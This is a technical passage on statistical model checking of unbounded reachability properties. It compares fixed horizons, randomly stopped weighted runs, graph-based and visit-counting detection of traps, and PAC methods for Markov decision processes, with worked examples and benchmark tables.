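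Even an analyst who knows the eigenvalue can cut runs too short by ignoring its multiplicity. For example, suppose a run passes through a corridor of 1,000 states, moving forward with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise staying put. It needs at least 1,000 steps to get through, and 2,000 on average. An analyst who considered only the eigenvalue, 0.5, might think seven steps were enough, because 0.5⁷ is less than 0.01. But the eigenvalue occurs 1,000 times, and the factor k^(m−1) in the formula accounts for the resulting delay.

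The horizon for the slow three-state chain depends heavily on what the analyst knows. The chain's p_min is 0.0001, and runs that reach the goal take 1,667 steps on average.

| What the analyst knows | Horizon for a truncation error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|
| p_min and the number of states | 1.4 × 10¹³ steps |
| The average time to the goal from the initial state | 167,000 steps |
| p_min, and that the goal is one step from any state that can reach it | 46,000 steps |
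| The average time to the goal from every state that can reach it | 23,000 steps |
| The exact truncation error, (1/6) × 0.9994^H | 4,700 steps |

### Looking for a horizon by simulation

Without any of these facts, lengthening the runs until the estimate stops changing is unsound. Consider a system that, on its first step, reaches the goal with probability 0.1, enters a dead end with probability 0.4 and enters a waiting state with probability 0.5. From the waiting state, it reaches the goal with probability 10⁻⁹ at each step and otherwise keeps waiting. The chance of reaching the goal is 0.1 within ten steps, still 0.1 to six decimal places within 1,000, and 0.1005 within a million. With 10,000 runs at each length, the sampling error of about 0.003 hides this increase, so the estimate appears to settle at 0.1 even though the true probability of eventually reaching the goal is 0.6.

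The observed time to the goal is just as misleading. The true average is about 830 million steps, but in runs of 1,000 steps practically every success occurs at the first step, which suggests L = 1 and a horizon of 100 steps for an error of 0.01.

Counting the undecided runs reveals the problem if the simulator can recognise the dead end. In 10,000 runs, about 1,000 reach the goal, 4,000 are trapped and 5,000 are undecided. The 95% interval is 0.094 to 0.610, which contains the true value. A sound search for a horizon must therefore track the share of decided runs rather than the estimate.

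Basu, Ghosh and He (2009) automated such a search in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking Using Bounded Until Properties*. For the property "A holds until B occurs", they call a run decided once it reaches B or a state in which neither A nor B holds. In the first phase, their program raises the run length k until the estimated share of decided runs reaches a target just below 1. In the second phase, it estimates the probability that the property holds within length k. Jennings, Ghosh and Basu (2012) published a later version of the method in *A two-phase approximation for model checking probabilistic unbounded until properties*.

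For a permitted error of 0.025 and 99% confidence, the target is to have 99.75% of runs decided, and the second phase uses 239,658 runs. In a small example model, 99.1% of runs were decided after 20 steps, but the program did not reach the target until 200 steps. It then estimated the probability at 0.661, and the whole calculation took 52 seconds.

By contrast, in a model of 40 dining philosophers, a standard problem about processes that compete for shared resources, the share of decided runs rose slowly at first and then quickly. It was only 1% after 11 steps and 19% after 31, but 98% after 95 and 99.8% after 108. The estimate was 0.0195, and the calculation took just under ten minutes. The program chooses the next k by extending the latest trend in a straight line, which can overshoot when the share rises this way, so Basu and colleagues added a binary search for a smaller k that still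 meets the target.

The first phase may stop at a length where the share of decided runs exceeds the target only by luck. To correct for this, the analyst can count the undecided runs again in the second phase and use the two Clopper-Pearson limits. If the second phase uses fresh runs, the resulting interval is sound however the analyst chose the length, and a poor choice only makes it wider.

A more serious limitation is that the search may never end, because a run never counts as decided if it gets stuck where A still holds but B is impossible. In plain reachability, A is always true, so no state rules out the goal by violating A. In the three-state chain, for example, the share of decided runs would never exceed 1/6 unless the analyst marked the dead end as a trap. The analyst can at least see this failure, whereas an estimate can settle on a wrong value without any sign of error.

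With PRISM's standard simulator, the user instead sets a maximum run length. Iowa State University's *Probabilistic Model Checking*, which describes a tool for the two-phase method, notes that users cannot in general choose a length that guarantees the requested error.

Lassaigne and Peyronnet describe a related stopping rule in their tool, APMC. It estimates the probability p_k of reaching the goal within k steps and, separately, the probability q of never reaching it. It stops once the estimate of p_k is within ε/3 of 1 minus the estimate of q. If each estimate is accurate to within ε/3, this gap and the two estimation errors add up to at most ε. Estimating q is difficult because it is also an unbounded problem. APMC uses a modified algorithm that looks for runs returning to an earlier state. In a Markov chain, such a return does not show that the run is stuck, so the estimate of q, and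 therefore the stopping rule, may be unreliable.

*A bounded statistical approach for model checking of unbounded until properties* (He, Jennings and colleagues, 2010) changes the model instead of searching for a horizon. It converts the test of whether a probability lies above or below a threshold into an equivalent test for a bounded property of a modified chain. An earlier method required a parameter that users were unlikely to choose correctly and worked only for models without loops. The new method avoids both restrictions, but Daca and colleagues note that it needs the transition graph to modify the chain.

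### Solving the end of a run exactly

An analyst who knows all the transition probabilities can also replace the end of a run with an exact calculation. *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* uses this idea. Now and then during a run, the algorithm checks how many states are still reachable. If there are fewer than a chosen number k, it extracts them as a separate small chain, calculates the exact probability of reaching the goal in that chain, and adds that probability to the total instead of a 0 or a 1. It also stores the result for later runs that visit the same state.

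Suppose a large model contains a copy of the slow three-state chain. An ordinary simulator might spend thousands of steps in it and then cut the run. The Bouquet algorithm can stop soon after the run enters the chain and give the run a score of 1/6. The Clopper-Pearson interval requires outcomes of 0 or 1, so it can't be used with fractional scores, but Hoeffding's inequality covers any scores between 0 and 1 and requires the same number of runs as Okamoto's bound.

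The experiments used randomly generated chains in which each state had relatively few successors. The size limit k was √n for n states, or about 316 for 100,000 states. The algorithm checked for a small remainder at 1% of steps, and it needed about 700 runs to match the accuracy of 1,000 ordinary ones. When the number of states reachable from each state was already available, it was also faster overall. When it had to work out these numbers during the simulation, it was slightly slower on a single property but sped up over three successive properties of the same model. Both methods were faster than an exact calculation for the whole chain.

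The algorithm reduces truncation error only for runs that enter a small enough remainder. Other runs continue to the maximum length and score 0 if they are still undecided. In densely connected chains, most runs never enter a small enough remainder, so the method offers little advantage over ordinary simulation. Its accuracy theorem compares it with ordinary simulation at the same maximum length, so the theorem does not bound the error from cutting runs at that length. To get an upper bound, the analyst still has to count undecided runs as successes.

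### Accumulated rewards

Cutting runs is harder to justify when estimating a reward, meaning a quantity such as energy use or repair time that builds up until the run reaches its goal. Cutting a run that would have succeeded later changes its contribution to a probability estimate by at most 1, but it can leave out an arbitrarily large reward. The analyst must therefore bound the rewards of runs that finish after the cutoff, weighted by the probability of those runs.

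Budde and colleagues account for the error with a "bounding set", a set of runs whose rewards all lie within fixed limits, chosen so that the runs outside it contribute less than ε to the mean. The analyst scores the outside runs as 0, computes a confidence interval for the mean of the resulting bounded quantity and adds ε to the interval's upper end, as with a truncated probability.

For a chain that reaches the goal with probability 1, they take all runs that do so within q blocks of S steps. As before, each block has a chance of at least p_min^S of reaching the goal. If r_max is the largest reward of any state, each block adds at most S × r_max to the total. Their condition for q is

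S × r_max × (1 − p_min^S)^q × (q − q × p_min^S + 1) / p_min^S < ε.

For the five-state reward example in the previous section, this comes to about 112 million blocks, or 560 million steps. A more careful sum over the late blocks reduces the count to about 63 million, which is hardly more practical.

The number of runs is an even greater obstacle. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number required is proportional to the square of the range of possible values. In this example, a run inside the bounding set could have a reward of up to 560 million, so estimating the mean of the bounded quantity to within 1 at 95% confidence would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ runs. For practical use, Budde and colleagues recommend their limit-PAC lower bounds instead.

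## Stopping runs at random and reweighting them

A fixed horizon rules out any success that takes longer. To avoid this, the simulator can end each run at random, with the same small probability p_T before every step. Every run then stops eventually, after at most 1/p_T steps on average, but runs of any length can still succeed.

### A test for dead ends

*On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2005) introduced the first statistical method for unbounded until, which uses random stopping. At each state of a simulated run, the algorithm checks whether the state is a goal and, if not, whether the goal is still reachable. To check reachability, it starts several side runs from the current state, each of which stops with probability p_T at each step. If any side run reaches the goal, the main run continues. If none does, the algorithm treats the state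 as a dead end and scores the main run as 0. The side runs require a simulator that can start from any state.

The test uses the smallest number of side runs, n, for which (1 − δ₂)ⁿ ≤ α, where α is the permitted error and δ₂ is the smallest success probability of a side run that the test should detect. For δ₂ = 0.01 and α = 0.005, n is 528. The algorithm halves α at each step of the main run to limit the total error, so each step needs about 69 more side runs than the one before.

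Random stopping makes successes look rarer than they are. A side run that would reach the goal after n steps lasts that long only with probability (1 − p_T)ⁿ, so longer successful runs are more likely to be cut off. In the three-state chain, where the true probability is 1/6, side runs with p_T = 0.1 succeed with probability 0.141. This bias doesn't matter if the test only has to distinguish zero from nonzero, unless stopping lowers a nonzero probability below δ₂.

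Sen and colleagues tried to rule this out with a theorem. They argued that in a model with N states, random stopping reduces a success probability p to no less than p(1 − p_T)^N. They therefore required the true probability from every state to be either 0 or above δ₂/(1 − p_T)^N. With their usual settings, δ₂ = 0.01 and p_T = 0.1, this threshold is 0.029 for ten states. For 44 states it exceeds 1, so no model that contains a goal state can meet the condition. They suggest setting p_T to 1/(cN) for some constant c, which keeps the threshold from growing with N. But the analyst must then know N, and the side runs get longer in proportion to N.

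This is the earlier method that He and colleagues criticised for working only on models without loops. Without loops, a run visits each state at most once, so every success takes fewer than N steps and the theorem holds. With loops, successes can take much longer. In the slow version of the three-state chain with p_T = 0.1, the side-run success probability should be at least 0.12 according to the theorem, but it is actually 0.0009. All 528 side runs then fail with probability 62%, although the test permits an error of only 0.5%. The algorithm repeats the test at every step, so it will almost certainly abandon a run long before the run could reach the goal. One of the models Sen and colleagues tried their tool on, a protocol for assigning network addresses, also has loops.

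### Weighting the successes

In *Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until*, Younes, Clarke and Zuliani (2010) stop the main runs at random and correct the bias with weights. The idea goes back to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who used it to solve systems of linear equations by random sampling. If p_T is the probability of stopping at each step, a run that reaches the goal after n steps scores (1 − p_T)^(−n) instead of 1, and every other run scores 0. With p_T = 0.1, for example, a run has a 35% chance of lasting ten steps, so a success after ten steps scores 2.87 to make up for similar runs that stopped early.

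The mean score is then exactly the probability of ever reaching the goal. To see this, take any path ω that first reaches the goal after n steps, and let P(ω) be its probability in the original model. The simulator produces this path with probability P(ω)(1 − p_T)ⁿ and gives it the score (1 − p_T)^(−n), so its contribution to the mean is

P(ω)(1 − p_T)ⁿ × (1 − p_T)^(−n) = P(ω).

Summing these contributions over all successful paths gives the probability of reaching the goal. The proof works for every p_T between 0 and 1 and for every model that moves in steps, even one with infinitely many states. It doesn't require a transition graph, a bound on p_min or a way to recognise traps.

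This is consistent with the impossibility proof for systems about which the analyst knows nothing, because even when the mean is correct, how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth depends on the variance.

### When the variance is finite

The variance is the mean of the squared score minus the square of the mean. A path of n steps contributes P(ω)(1 − p_T)^(−n) to the mean of the squared score. In the three-state chain, the probability of reaching the goal at exactly step n is 0.1 × 0.4^(n−1), and summing over n gives

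0.1/(0.6 − p_T).

For p_T = 0.1 this is 0.2, so the variance is 0.2 − 1/36, or about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for plain yes/no trials. An analyst would thus need about a quarter more runs for the same precision, a modest increase given that the runs always end. But the variance grows as p_T approaches 0.6 and is infinite when p_T is 0.6 or more.

The 0.6 is 1 minus the chain's second-largest eigenvalue, 0.4. In a finite chain, the probability of first reaching the goal at step n eventually shrinks roughly like λⁿ, where λ is this eigenvalue, while the weight grows like (1 − p_T)^(−n). The sum is finite if the probability shrinks faster than the weight grows, so the condition is

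p_T < 1 − λ.

In the slow version of the chain, λ is 0.9994 and p_T must be below 0.0006. Runs that enter the dead end then last more than 1,600 steps on average, because the simulator does not detect the dead end and only random stopping ends them.

But λ is as hard to find as the answer itself. Younes and colleagues connect the choice of p_T to iterative numerical methods for the same problem, whose speed also depends on this eigenvalue. Those methods therefore converge slowly on a chain that needs a very small p_T.

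An analyst who knows p_min and the number of states S can avoid the eigenvalue calculation, because 1 − λ is at least p_min^S/S. For five states and p_min = 0.05, any p_T below 6.25 × 10⁻⁸ is safe. But a trapped run would last at least 16 million steps on average, so using this bound has much the same drawback as a fixed horizon calculated from the same facts.

### What infinite variance looks like

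If p_T is too large, the estimates look stable but are usually too low. Suppose an analyst simulates the slow chain 10,000 times with p_T = 0.01, well above the limit of 0.0006. About 93 runs reach the goal. There is an 85% chance that none of them takes more than 600 steps, and in those cases the estimate averages 0.05, less than a third of the true value of 0.167. The usual standard error is then typically below 0.02, so the upper end of a textbook 95% interval is near 0.085.

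The missing probability is in rare long runs with very large weights. A success after 1,000 steps scores about 23,000 and would by itself add 2.3 to the estimate, pushing it above 1. The chance of any success that late in 10,000 runs is about 0.2%. The estimate is correct on average only because these rare, very high estimates balance the many low ones.

Adding runs improves the estimate very slowly. With a million runs, there is again an 85% chance that no successful run takes more than about 1,030 steps, and in that case the estimate averages 0.077. Repeating the whole experiment would not expose the problem, because most repetitions would also give estimates that are too low.

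### Confidence intervals for weighted runs

The weights have no upper limit even when the variance is finite, so neither the Clopper-Pearson interval nor Hoeffding's inequality applies. As with unlimited rewards, samples alone cannot give a sound upper bound on the mean.

Younes and colleagues instead decide how many runs to simulate with a rule by Y. S. Chow and Herbert Robbins. After every run, the analyst computes a confidence interval from the scores so far, using the normal approximation, and stops once its half-width is at most the desired error ε. Chow and Robbins proved that if the variance is finite, the probability that the final interval contains the true mean approaches the stated confidence as ε goes to 0, though it may be lower for any particular ε.

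One reason is that the normal interval is only approximate. Another is that the analyst stops when the sample looks precise, and a sample that happens to contain no large scores has a small standard deviation and a mean that is too low. For example, suppose a system fails at its first step with probability 0.02 and otherwise shuts down safely. An analyst who wants an error of at most 0.01 applies this simple form of the rule after a minimum of 100 runs. With probability 13%, none of the first 100 runs fails, so the standard deviation is zero and the rule stops with an interval of 0 ± 0.01, which excludes the true value of 0.02. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value at most 5% of the time.

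The same problem affects intervals that are sound for a fixed number of runs. Kueffner and colleagues point out that, as sampling continues, the running average will with probability 1 infinitely often leave any band around the true value whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t samples. An analyst who may stop at any time can therefore stop when the interval misses the true value. Kueffner and colleagues propose confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously with the stated confidence. But the versions for bounded scores do not cover unbounded weights. Budde and colleagues found that six of the ten tools they surveyed for estimating a probability to a requested precision used the Chow-Robbins rule or a close variant by default.

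The limit-PAC procedure of Budde and colleagues can still give a sound lower bound, because it also works for weighted scores, whatever their variance. With 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, it sets the top 1.36% of scores to zero. For the slow chain with p_T = 0.0001, this typically gives a lower bound of about 0.14. With p_T = 0.01 it gives 0, because fewer than 1.36% of the runs succeed. The bound approaches the true value as the number of runs grows, even if p_T stays the same, whereas with a fixed horizon the analyst must also lengthen the runs.

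### Sensitivity to the stopping probability

Daca and colleagues tested random stopping on a set of benchmark models with p_T set to 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. They used the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps sampling until the evidence favours one side of a threshold, and allowed 15 minutes per experiment. The table shows the number of runs and total time for five of the models.

| Model | p_T = 10⁻³ | p_T = 10⁻⁴ | p_T = 10⁻⁵ |
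|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth, smallest version | 43,764 runs, 185 s | 3,389 runs, 16 s | 463 runs, 6 s |
| Retransmission protocol, smallest version | 258 runs, 3 s | 258 runs, 14 s | 258 runs, 107 s |
| Anonymity protocol, smallest version | 7,947 runs, 29 s | 7,477 runs, 253 s | No result |
| Fault-tolerant circuit, smallest version | 140,880 runs, 571 s | 21,829 runs, 231 s | No result |
| Artificial chain with 41 states | Wrong answer | No result | No result |

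No single stopping probability was best for all models. In the Bluetooth model, runs take about 500 steps, and a probability of 10⁻³ ends many of them too early. Reducing it to 10⁻⁵ cut the number of runs by a factor of almost 100. In the retransmission protocol, the same change left the number of runs at 258 but made each run about 100 times longer.

The wrong answer came from a chain in which runs keep falling back towards the start. Runs of this chain took 2.2 million steps on average with a method that recognises dead ends from the transition graph. At p_T = 10⁻³, only about one run in 2,000 would last long enough to finish. Daca and colleagues calculate that 1 − λ is below 2⁻²⁰ for this chain, or about one in a million, so even the smallest of the three p_T values was at least ten times too large. They add that p_T must shrink exponentially with the number of states in chains of this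 kind.

For their main comparison, they set p_T to 10⁻⁴ after finding by experiment that it was low enough to give correct results. They could check this because an exact calculation was available for many of the models, including the 41-state chain, where it took two seconds. An analyst who needs simulation because the model is too large for an exact calculation cannot choose p_T this way.

### Other ways to stop at random

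Chang-Han Rhee and Peter Glynn developed a more general form of this idea. To estimate the limit of a series of ever better approximations, their method computes a random number of correction terms and divides each term by the probability of computing it. The estimate equals the limit on average, even though every calculation is finite. Weighted reachability is the special case in which the nth term is 1 if the run first reaches the goal at step n and 0 otherwise.

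In this general form, the stopping probability can vary from step to step. For instance, a run could last at least n steps with probability n^(−1.5), and a success at step n could score n^1.5. Runs would then take fewer than three steps on average, and the variance would be finite for every finite chain, because the probability of a late success shrinks exponentially while the weight grows only as a power of n. But the variance can still be very large. For the slow three-state chain it is about 15,000, so an analyst would need roughly 100,000 times as many runs as with plain yes/no trials. The analyst could not calculate this number without already knowing how slowly the chain reaches its goal.

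## Stopping a run when the goal can no longer be reached

Random stopping ends runs at moments unrelated to their outcome, so successful runs need weights. If the simulator can instead detect that a run can no longer reach the goal, it can stop the run and score it 0. Every score is then 0 or 1 again, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies. An analyst who has the transition graph can do this without error, but having only a lower bound on p_min introduces a small error of known size.

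### Using the transition graph

Younes and colleagues described the graph-based method in the same paper as their weighted runs. Before the simulation, a program starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state that has a transition into the set, until there are none left to add. The remaining states are hopeless, because no path leads from them to the goal. The simulator then follows each run until it enters a goal state, which scores 1, or a hopeless state, which scores 0.

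In the three-state chain of the first section, the program starts with a set containing only the goal and adds the start state. The dead end has no arrow into this set, so the goal cannot be reached from it. Each run now ends as soon as it leaves the start state.

Each run gets the same score it would get if it were simulated forever, because a run that enters a hopeless state has probability 0 of reaching the goal later, and the simulator never stops a run that could still reach it. The probability that a run scores 1 is therefore the probability of ever reaching the goal, and the only remaining error is statistical.

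In a finite chain, every run also ends with probability 1, because an undecided run has at least a fixed positive chance of ending in each block of steps (see the block argument in the section on fixed horizons). The simulation doesn't require the value of this chance, but a run can be long.

The backward search uses the transitions between states but not their probabilities. If the analyst leaves out a transition that exists, the simulator may stop runs that could still reach the goal, which makes the estimate too low. Adding one that does not exist may cause the search to miss some states that cannot reach the goal, and runs that enter those states may never end. When the goal is a catastrophe, an analyst who is unsure about a transition should therefore include it.

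A state can be hopeless, meaning that the goal cannot be reached from it, without belonging to a bottom strongly connected component (BSCC). For example, a protocol that has begun to abort may take hundreds of clean-up steps before it enters a BSCC, and every state along the way is hopeless. *Learning Methods for Statistical Model Checking of DTMC* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2026) reports that 85,376 of the 115,710 states in one version of a contract-signing protocol are hopeless. A simulator that has the graph can stop a run as soon as it enters one of these states.

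### Where the graph becomes the bottleneck

Younes and colleagues tried the method on two models. The first was a polling system, in which a server attends to several stations in turn. It had up to about 10¹³ states, and the test needed about 1,200 runs. The second was a tandem queue, in which customers pass through two waiting lines. The graph-based test needed 446 runs on this model, while random stopping needed 105,967. Random stopping needs many runs when the path to the goal is long, because few runs reach the goal before they are stopped.

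The backward search works on whole sets of states at once, because 10¹³ states are too many to list one by one. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a data structure that is compact when the set's members follow a regular pattern, so how well the search works depends on the model.

Daca and colleagues timed the search separately. It took 80 of the method's 83 seconds in the smallest Bluetooth model and 530 of 537 seconds in a leader-election protocol. Calculating the probability exactly took 78 seconds for the first model and 491 for the second, so simulation saved no time. In the largest anonymity protocol, with 68 million states, the search took only 1.9 seconds and the whole method 4.0, while the exact calculation exceeded its limit of 15 minutes. The method is thus most useful when the graph has a regular structure but the probabilities take a long time to calculate.

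An analyst who can find only some of the hopeless states can still stop the runs that reach them. For example, if the protocol's text shows that nothing can happen after an "aborted" flag is set, the simulator can stop every run that sets the flag. Other runs may remain undecided, and the analyst must then allow for the possibility that all of them would reach the goal, as with a fixed horizon.

### Recognising a trap from a single run

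Without the graph, the simulator has to infer from the run itself that the run is trapped. The method of Daca and colleagues needs only a lower bound on p_min, and it can start every simulation in the initial state.

As the run proceeds, the program builds a graph of the transitions seen so far and checks whether the run's most recent states form a BSCC of this graph. If they do, this set of states is the run's current candidate. Suppose a run visits the states s, t, u, t, t, u, t, u in that order. The observed graph has arrows from s to t, between t and u in both directions, and from t to itself. The candidate is {t, u}, because the run can move between these two states and the program has seen no transition that leaves the set.

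The candidate is a true BSCC unless the program has missed an exit. If there is an exit, at least one state in the set has a transition out of it with probability at least p_min. The chance that the run leaves this state k times without ever taking the exit is at most

(1 − p_min)^k.

Any state in the set could have an unseen exit, so the record must contain at least k departures from every state. The last state in the record needs one extra visit because the run has not yet left it after the latest one. In the example, the run has left u only twice, so k is 2. With p_min = 0.01, the bound on the chance of a missed exit is still 98%.

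A run can have many candidates before it reaches a real BSCC. For example, a run that begins a, b, b, a, c, c first has the candidate {b}, then {a, b} when it returns to a, and finally {c}. The program could make a mistake on each new candidate. A run in a chain with S states can have up to 2S − 1 candidates, but the analyst may not know S.

Daca and colleagues solve this by demanding more evidence from each successive candidate. If δ is the permitted error probability for the whole run, the ith candidate must pass with

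k_i = (i − log₂ δ) / (−log₂(1 − p_min))

visits to each state. This value makes (1 − p_min)^(k_i) equal to δ/2^i. The first candidate therefore gets half of the permitted error, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. By the union bound, the probability of at least one mistake is no larger than the sum of these shares, which is δ, however many candidates there are.

The program starts counting visits to a set's states only when the set becomes a candidate. It picked the set because the run had stayed inside it, so it must not also use that part of the run as evidence that the run cannot leave. In a finite chain, the run eventually enters a true BSCC and visits each of its states as often as required, so the program stops with probability 1.

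### The cost of ruling out a rare exit

For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the first candidate needs 757 visits to each state, and each later candidate needs about 69 more visits per state than the one before. The earlier figure of about 500 was for 99% confidence in a single candidate. A dead end with one state needs only 757 steps, but a trap with a thousand states needs at least 757,000, and usually many more, because the run returns to some states much less often than to others.

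With p_min = 10⁻⁹, the same formula gives 7.6 × 10⁹ visits to each state. At a million steps per second, a run that enters a one-state dead end would take more than two hours to finish. If all 18,445 runs from the first section's example ended this way, they would take more than four years.

For small p_min, the number of visits required for the first candidate is approximately ln(2/δ)/p_min. An exit with probability p_min would take 1/p_min visits on average to occur, so for δ = 0.001 the program waits about 7.6 times that long. If the exit existed, the run would have taken it in that time with a probability of at least 99.95%. Visit counting therefore does not shorten the simulation needed to check whether a system in normal operation has a very rare route to failure, because the run must still be long enough that the failure would be likely to occur if the route existed.

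The method saves time when the traps are small and no transition in the model is very rare. Even one rare transition raises the number of visits required in every trap, because the formula uses the same p_min everywhere. Suppose all probabilities in a model are at least 0.5, so that the method requires 11 visits to a dead end. If an engineer adds a fault with probability 10⁻⁹ elsewhere in the model, the requirement rises to 7.6 billion visits for every dead end. An analyst who knows a separate lower bound on the probabilities of the transitions out of each state can avoid this by using those bounds in the formula instead of the global one.

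### How the methods compare on benchmarks

Daca and colleagues built visit counting into PRISM and compared it with random stopping, the graph-based method and PRISM's exact calculation. They set δ to 0.001, averaged the simulation results over five experiments and allowed 15 minutes and 5 gigabytes of memory for each. To save time, their program checked for candidates only every 1,000 steps, which does not affect the guarantee. In the table, the second-to-last column includes the time for the backward search, and "no result" means the method ran out of time or memory. Some of the state counts come from their journal version.

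| Model | States | Visit counting | Random stopping, p_T = 10⁻⁴ | Known graph | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth, middle version | 569,000 | 3.8 s | 50 s | 284 s | 261 s |
| Retransmission protocol, middle version | 40 million | 20 s | 17 s | 824 s | No result |
| Anonymity protocol, largest version | 68 million | 5.6 s | 340 s | 4.0 s | No result |
| Fault-tolerant circuit, largest version | 67 million | 6.8 s | 370 s | 148 s | No result |
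| Contract signing, largest version | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 31 s | No result | No result | No result |
| Long corridors ending in 500-state rings | 6,002 | 431 s | 219 s | 3.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Artificial chain | 41 | No result | No result | 514 s | 2.0 s |

Visit counting did best on the large protocol models, where each BSCC has a single state and p_min is between 0.0078 and 0.5. It was the only method that finished on the contract-signing model. Its runs are longer because it works without knowing the graph, but often not by much. Runs averaged 824 steps instead of 110 in the largest anonymity protocol, and 3,343 instead of 3,080 in the largest version of the fault-tolerant circuit.

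Some fast results don't show that the program recognises traps quickly. In one tandem queue, p_min is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the program would need more than 300,000 visits to each state to declare a trap. The average run had only 501 steps because the runs ended when they reached the goal. Runs of the leader-election protocol took seven steps for the same reason. Checking another model, a grid with up to 250,000 states in one BSCC, took 6 to 8 seconds because runs rarely enter the BSCCs that contain no goal.

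In a second experiment on such models, reaching a state did not end the run. Daca and colleagues tested properties in linear temporal logic that depend on what happens again and again in the BSCC, so the program had to explore the whole BSCC. Visit counting had taken 3.4 seconds on the largest tandem queue in the reachability test, but now it ran out of time, while the exact calculation took 221 seconds. Visit counting also ran out of time on a small version of the grid, for which the exact calculation took 110 seconds.

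The artificial models show the effects of size and depth separately. In one family, a run passes through a corridor of 1,000 states and ends in a ring. Visit counting took 7.8 seconds with rings of 5 states, 12 seconds with rings of 50, and 431 seconds with rings of 500. With the largest rings, its runs averaged about 178,000 steps, compared with about 1,000 for the graph-based method, which can stop a run as soon as the goal can no longer be reached.

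Lengthening the corridor has a similar effect because a run can linger in any corridor state and turn it into a false candidate. With rings of 5 states, the time rose to 52 seconds for a corridor of 10,000 states and to 604 seconds for one of 100,000. Since p_min is 0.5 here, the run must visit each state of the first candidate 11 times, but each state of the thousandth 1,010 times.

The 41-state chain is hard for a different reason. Its runs fall back so often that the candidates grow and collapse many times. Visit counting took 59 seconds with 37 states and timed out with 39. With so few states, the exact calculation is the obvious choice.

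### Which way the error points

The remaining error in visit counting can only lower a run's score. The program scores a run 1 only if the run reached the goal, so a 1 is always correct, but it may wrongly score a run 0 if it missed an exit that leads to the goal. If p is the true probability of ever reaching the goal, the expected score lies between p − δ and p.

More runs do not remove this bias. The Clopper-Pearson interval covers the expected score, not p. To get a sound interval for p, the analyst keeps the lower end and adds δ to the upper end. If the goal is a catastrophe, leaving out δ makes the system look safer than the evidence supports.

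The correction can be larger than the statistical error. Suppose that 10,000 runs all end in apparent traps and none reaches the catastrophe. The upper Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.00037, but with δ = 0.001 the sound upper bound is 0.00137. The required number of visits grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With p_min = 0.01, reducing δ to one in a million increases the visits required for the first candidate from 757 to 1,444 and makes the correction negligible.

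The same correction applies to tests of whether the probability lies above or below a threshold. Such tests have an indifference region, a narrow band around the threshold in which either answer is acceptable. Daca and colleagues shrink this band by δ on the side where the missed successes could change the result, which requires slightly more runs.

For general properties in linear temporal logic, such as "the system returns to service again and again", the error can go in either direction. The program evaluates the property from the states in the supposed trap. If it misses an exit from the trap, the run might end in other states where the property has the opposite value. The expected score can then be up to δ too low or too high, so the analyst has to widen the interval at both ends.

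The bias stays below δ only if the program checks for traps separately in each run. If it saves each trap it finds and ends later runs as soon as they enter one, a single false trap would corrupt every later run that enters it. The analyst can guard against this by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of runs. With 10,000 runs and a total error probability of 0.01 for the saved list, each run gets δ = 10⁻⁶, which requires the 1,444 visits calculated above. Every trap on the list is then real with probability at least 99%.

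### When an agent or an adversary chooses the actions

In a Markov decision process, the probability of reaching the goal depends on the policy. If the goal is a catastrophe and an adversary may choose the actions, the analyst needs the highest probability that any policy can achieve. The analyst cannot find it by simulating every policy, because even with 100 states and two actions in each, there are about 10³⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same state.

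A run may also stay among a few states only because of the actions chosen. Suppose a machine can switch between "idle" and "standby" indefinitely, and in either state an operator can press a button that leads to the catastrophe with probability 0.3 and to a safe shutdown otherwise. If the machine switches back and forth for a million steps, we learn only that nobody has pressed the button. The two states form an end component, which is a set of states where suitable actions can keep the system forever while it continues to visit each of them. Unlike a BSCC, an end component may have an exit that the agent has chosen not to take.

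End components can also keep a calculated upper bound on the highest probability too high. The standard method starts with a bound of 1 for every undecided state, then repeatedly replaces each state's bound with the highest value that any of its actions gives. Idle and standby both keep the bound 1 because each can switch to the other, so their bounds never fall to the true value of 0.3. Merging the end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that leave it solves this problem. Pressing the button is then the only option, and the bound drops to 0.3.

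Methods for unknown decision processes therefore learn a model instead of scoring whole runs. They count how often each action in each state leads to each successor, and compute confidence intervals for the transition probabilities. Next they calculate the lowest and highest values that these intervals allow for the best achievable probability. If the two values are too far apart, they collect more samples and repeat the calculation.

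Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, presented the first practical algorithm of this kind with a PAC guarantee for unbounded reachability. It needs either a bound on p_min or information about the graph, and it also covers two-player games. Earlier methods with this guarantee would have taken longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states, whereas this algorithm often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

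Repeating the calculation until the bounds are close enough creates the stopping problem described in the previous section. Kueffner and colleagues found that six of the seven methods they reviewed allow the full permitted error in every round, which invalidates the methods' proofs of correctness. Only the method of Ashok and colleagues divides the error among the rounds, although a bug in its original program kept it from doing so properly. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which the existing programs reliably gave wrong answers, which they attribute to the very wide intervals those programs use.

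Their own method first divides the permitted error among all state-action pairs, then tracks each pair with a confidence sequence. This lets the program update its bounds after every sample and direct the simulation towards the actions that currently look most likely to reach the goal. Their most efficient version directly tests which average values over the successors are consistent with the data, instead of estimating the individual transition probabilities.

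In their experiments, the analyst knows the graph but not the probabilities. They scored each method by how many samples it needed relative to the best method on the same model, averaged over all models. Their most efficient version scored 1.3. The method of Ashok and colleagues, reimplemented without the bug, scored 50, which is where the reported saving of roughly fifty-fold comes from.

Confidence sequences explain only part of this difference. The older loop of sampling, inferring and solving scored 5.9 when Kueffner and colleagues gave it Clopper-Pearson intervals and a better schedule for its rounds. The reimplemented baseline also collects runs in batches a thousand times larger than those of a statistically similar variant, which scored 22. With batches this large, a program may collect far more samples than it needs on an easy model before it first checks whether it can stop.

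If the analyst knows only p_min, the program must first learn the graph in the way described earlier, which here means trying every available action often enough.

### Perfect simulation

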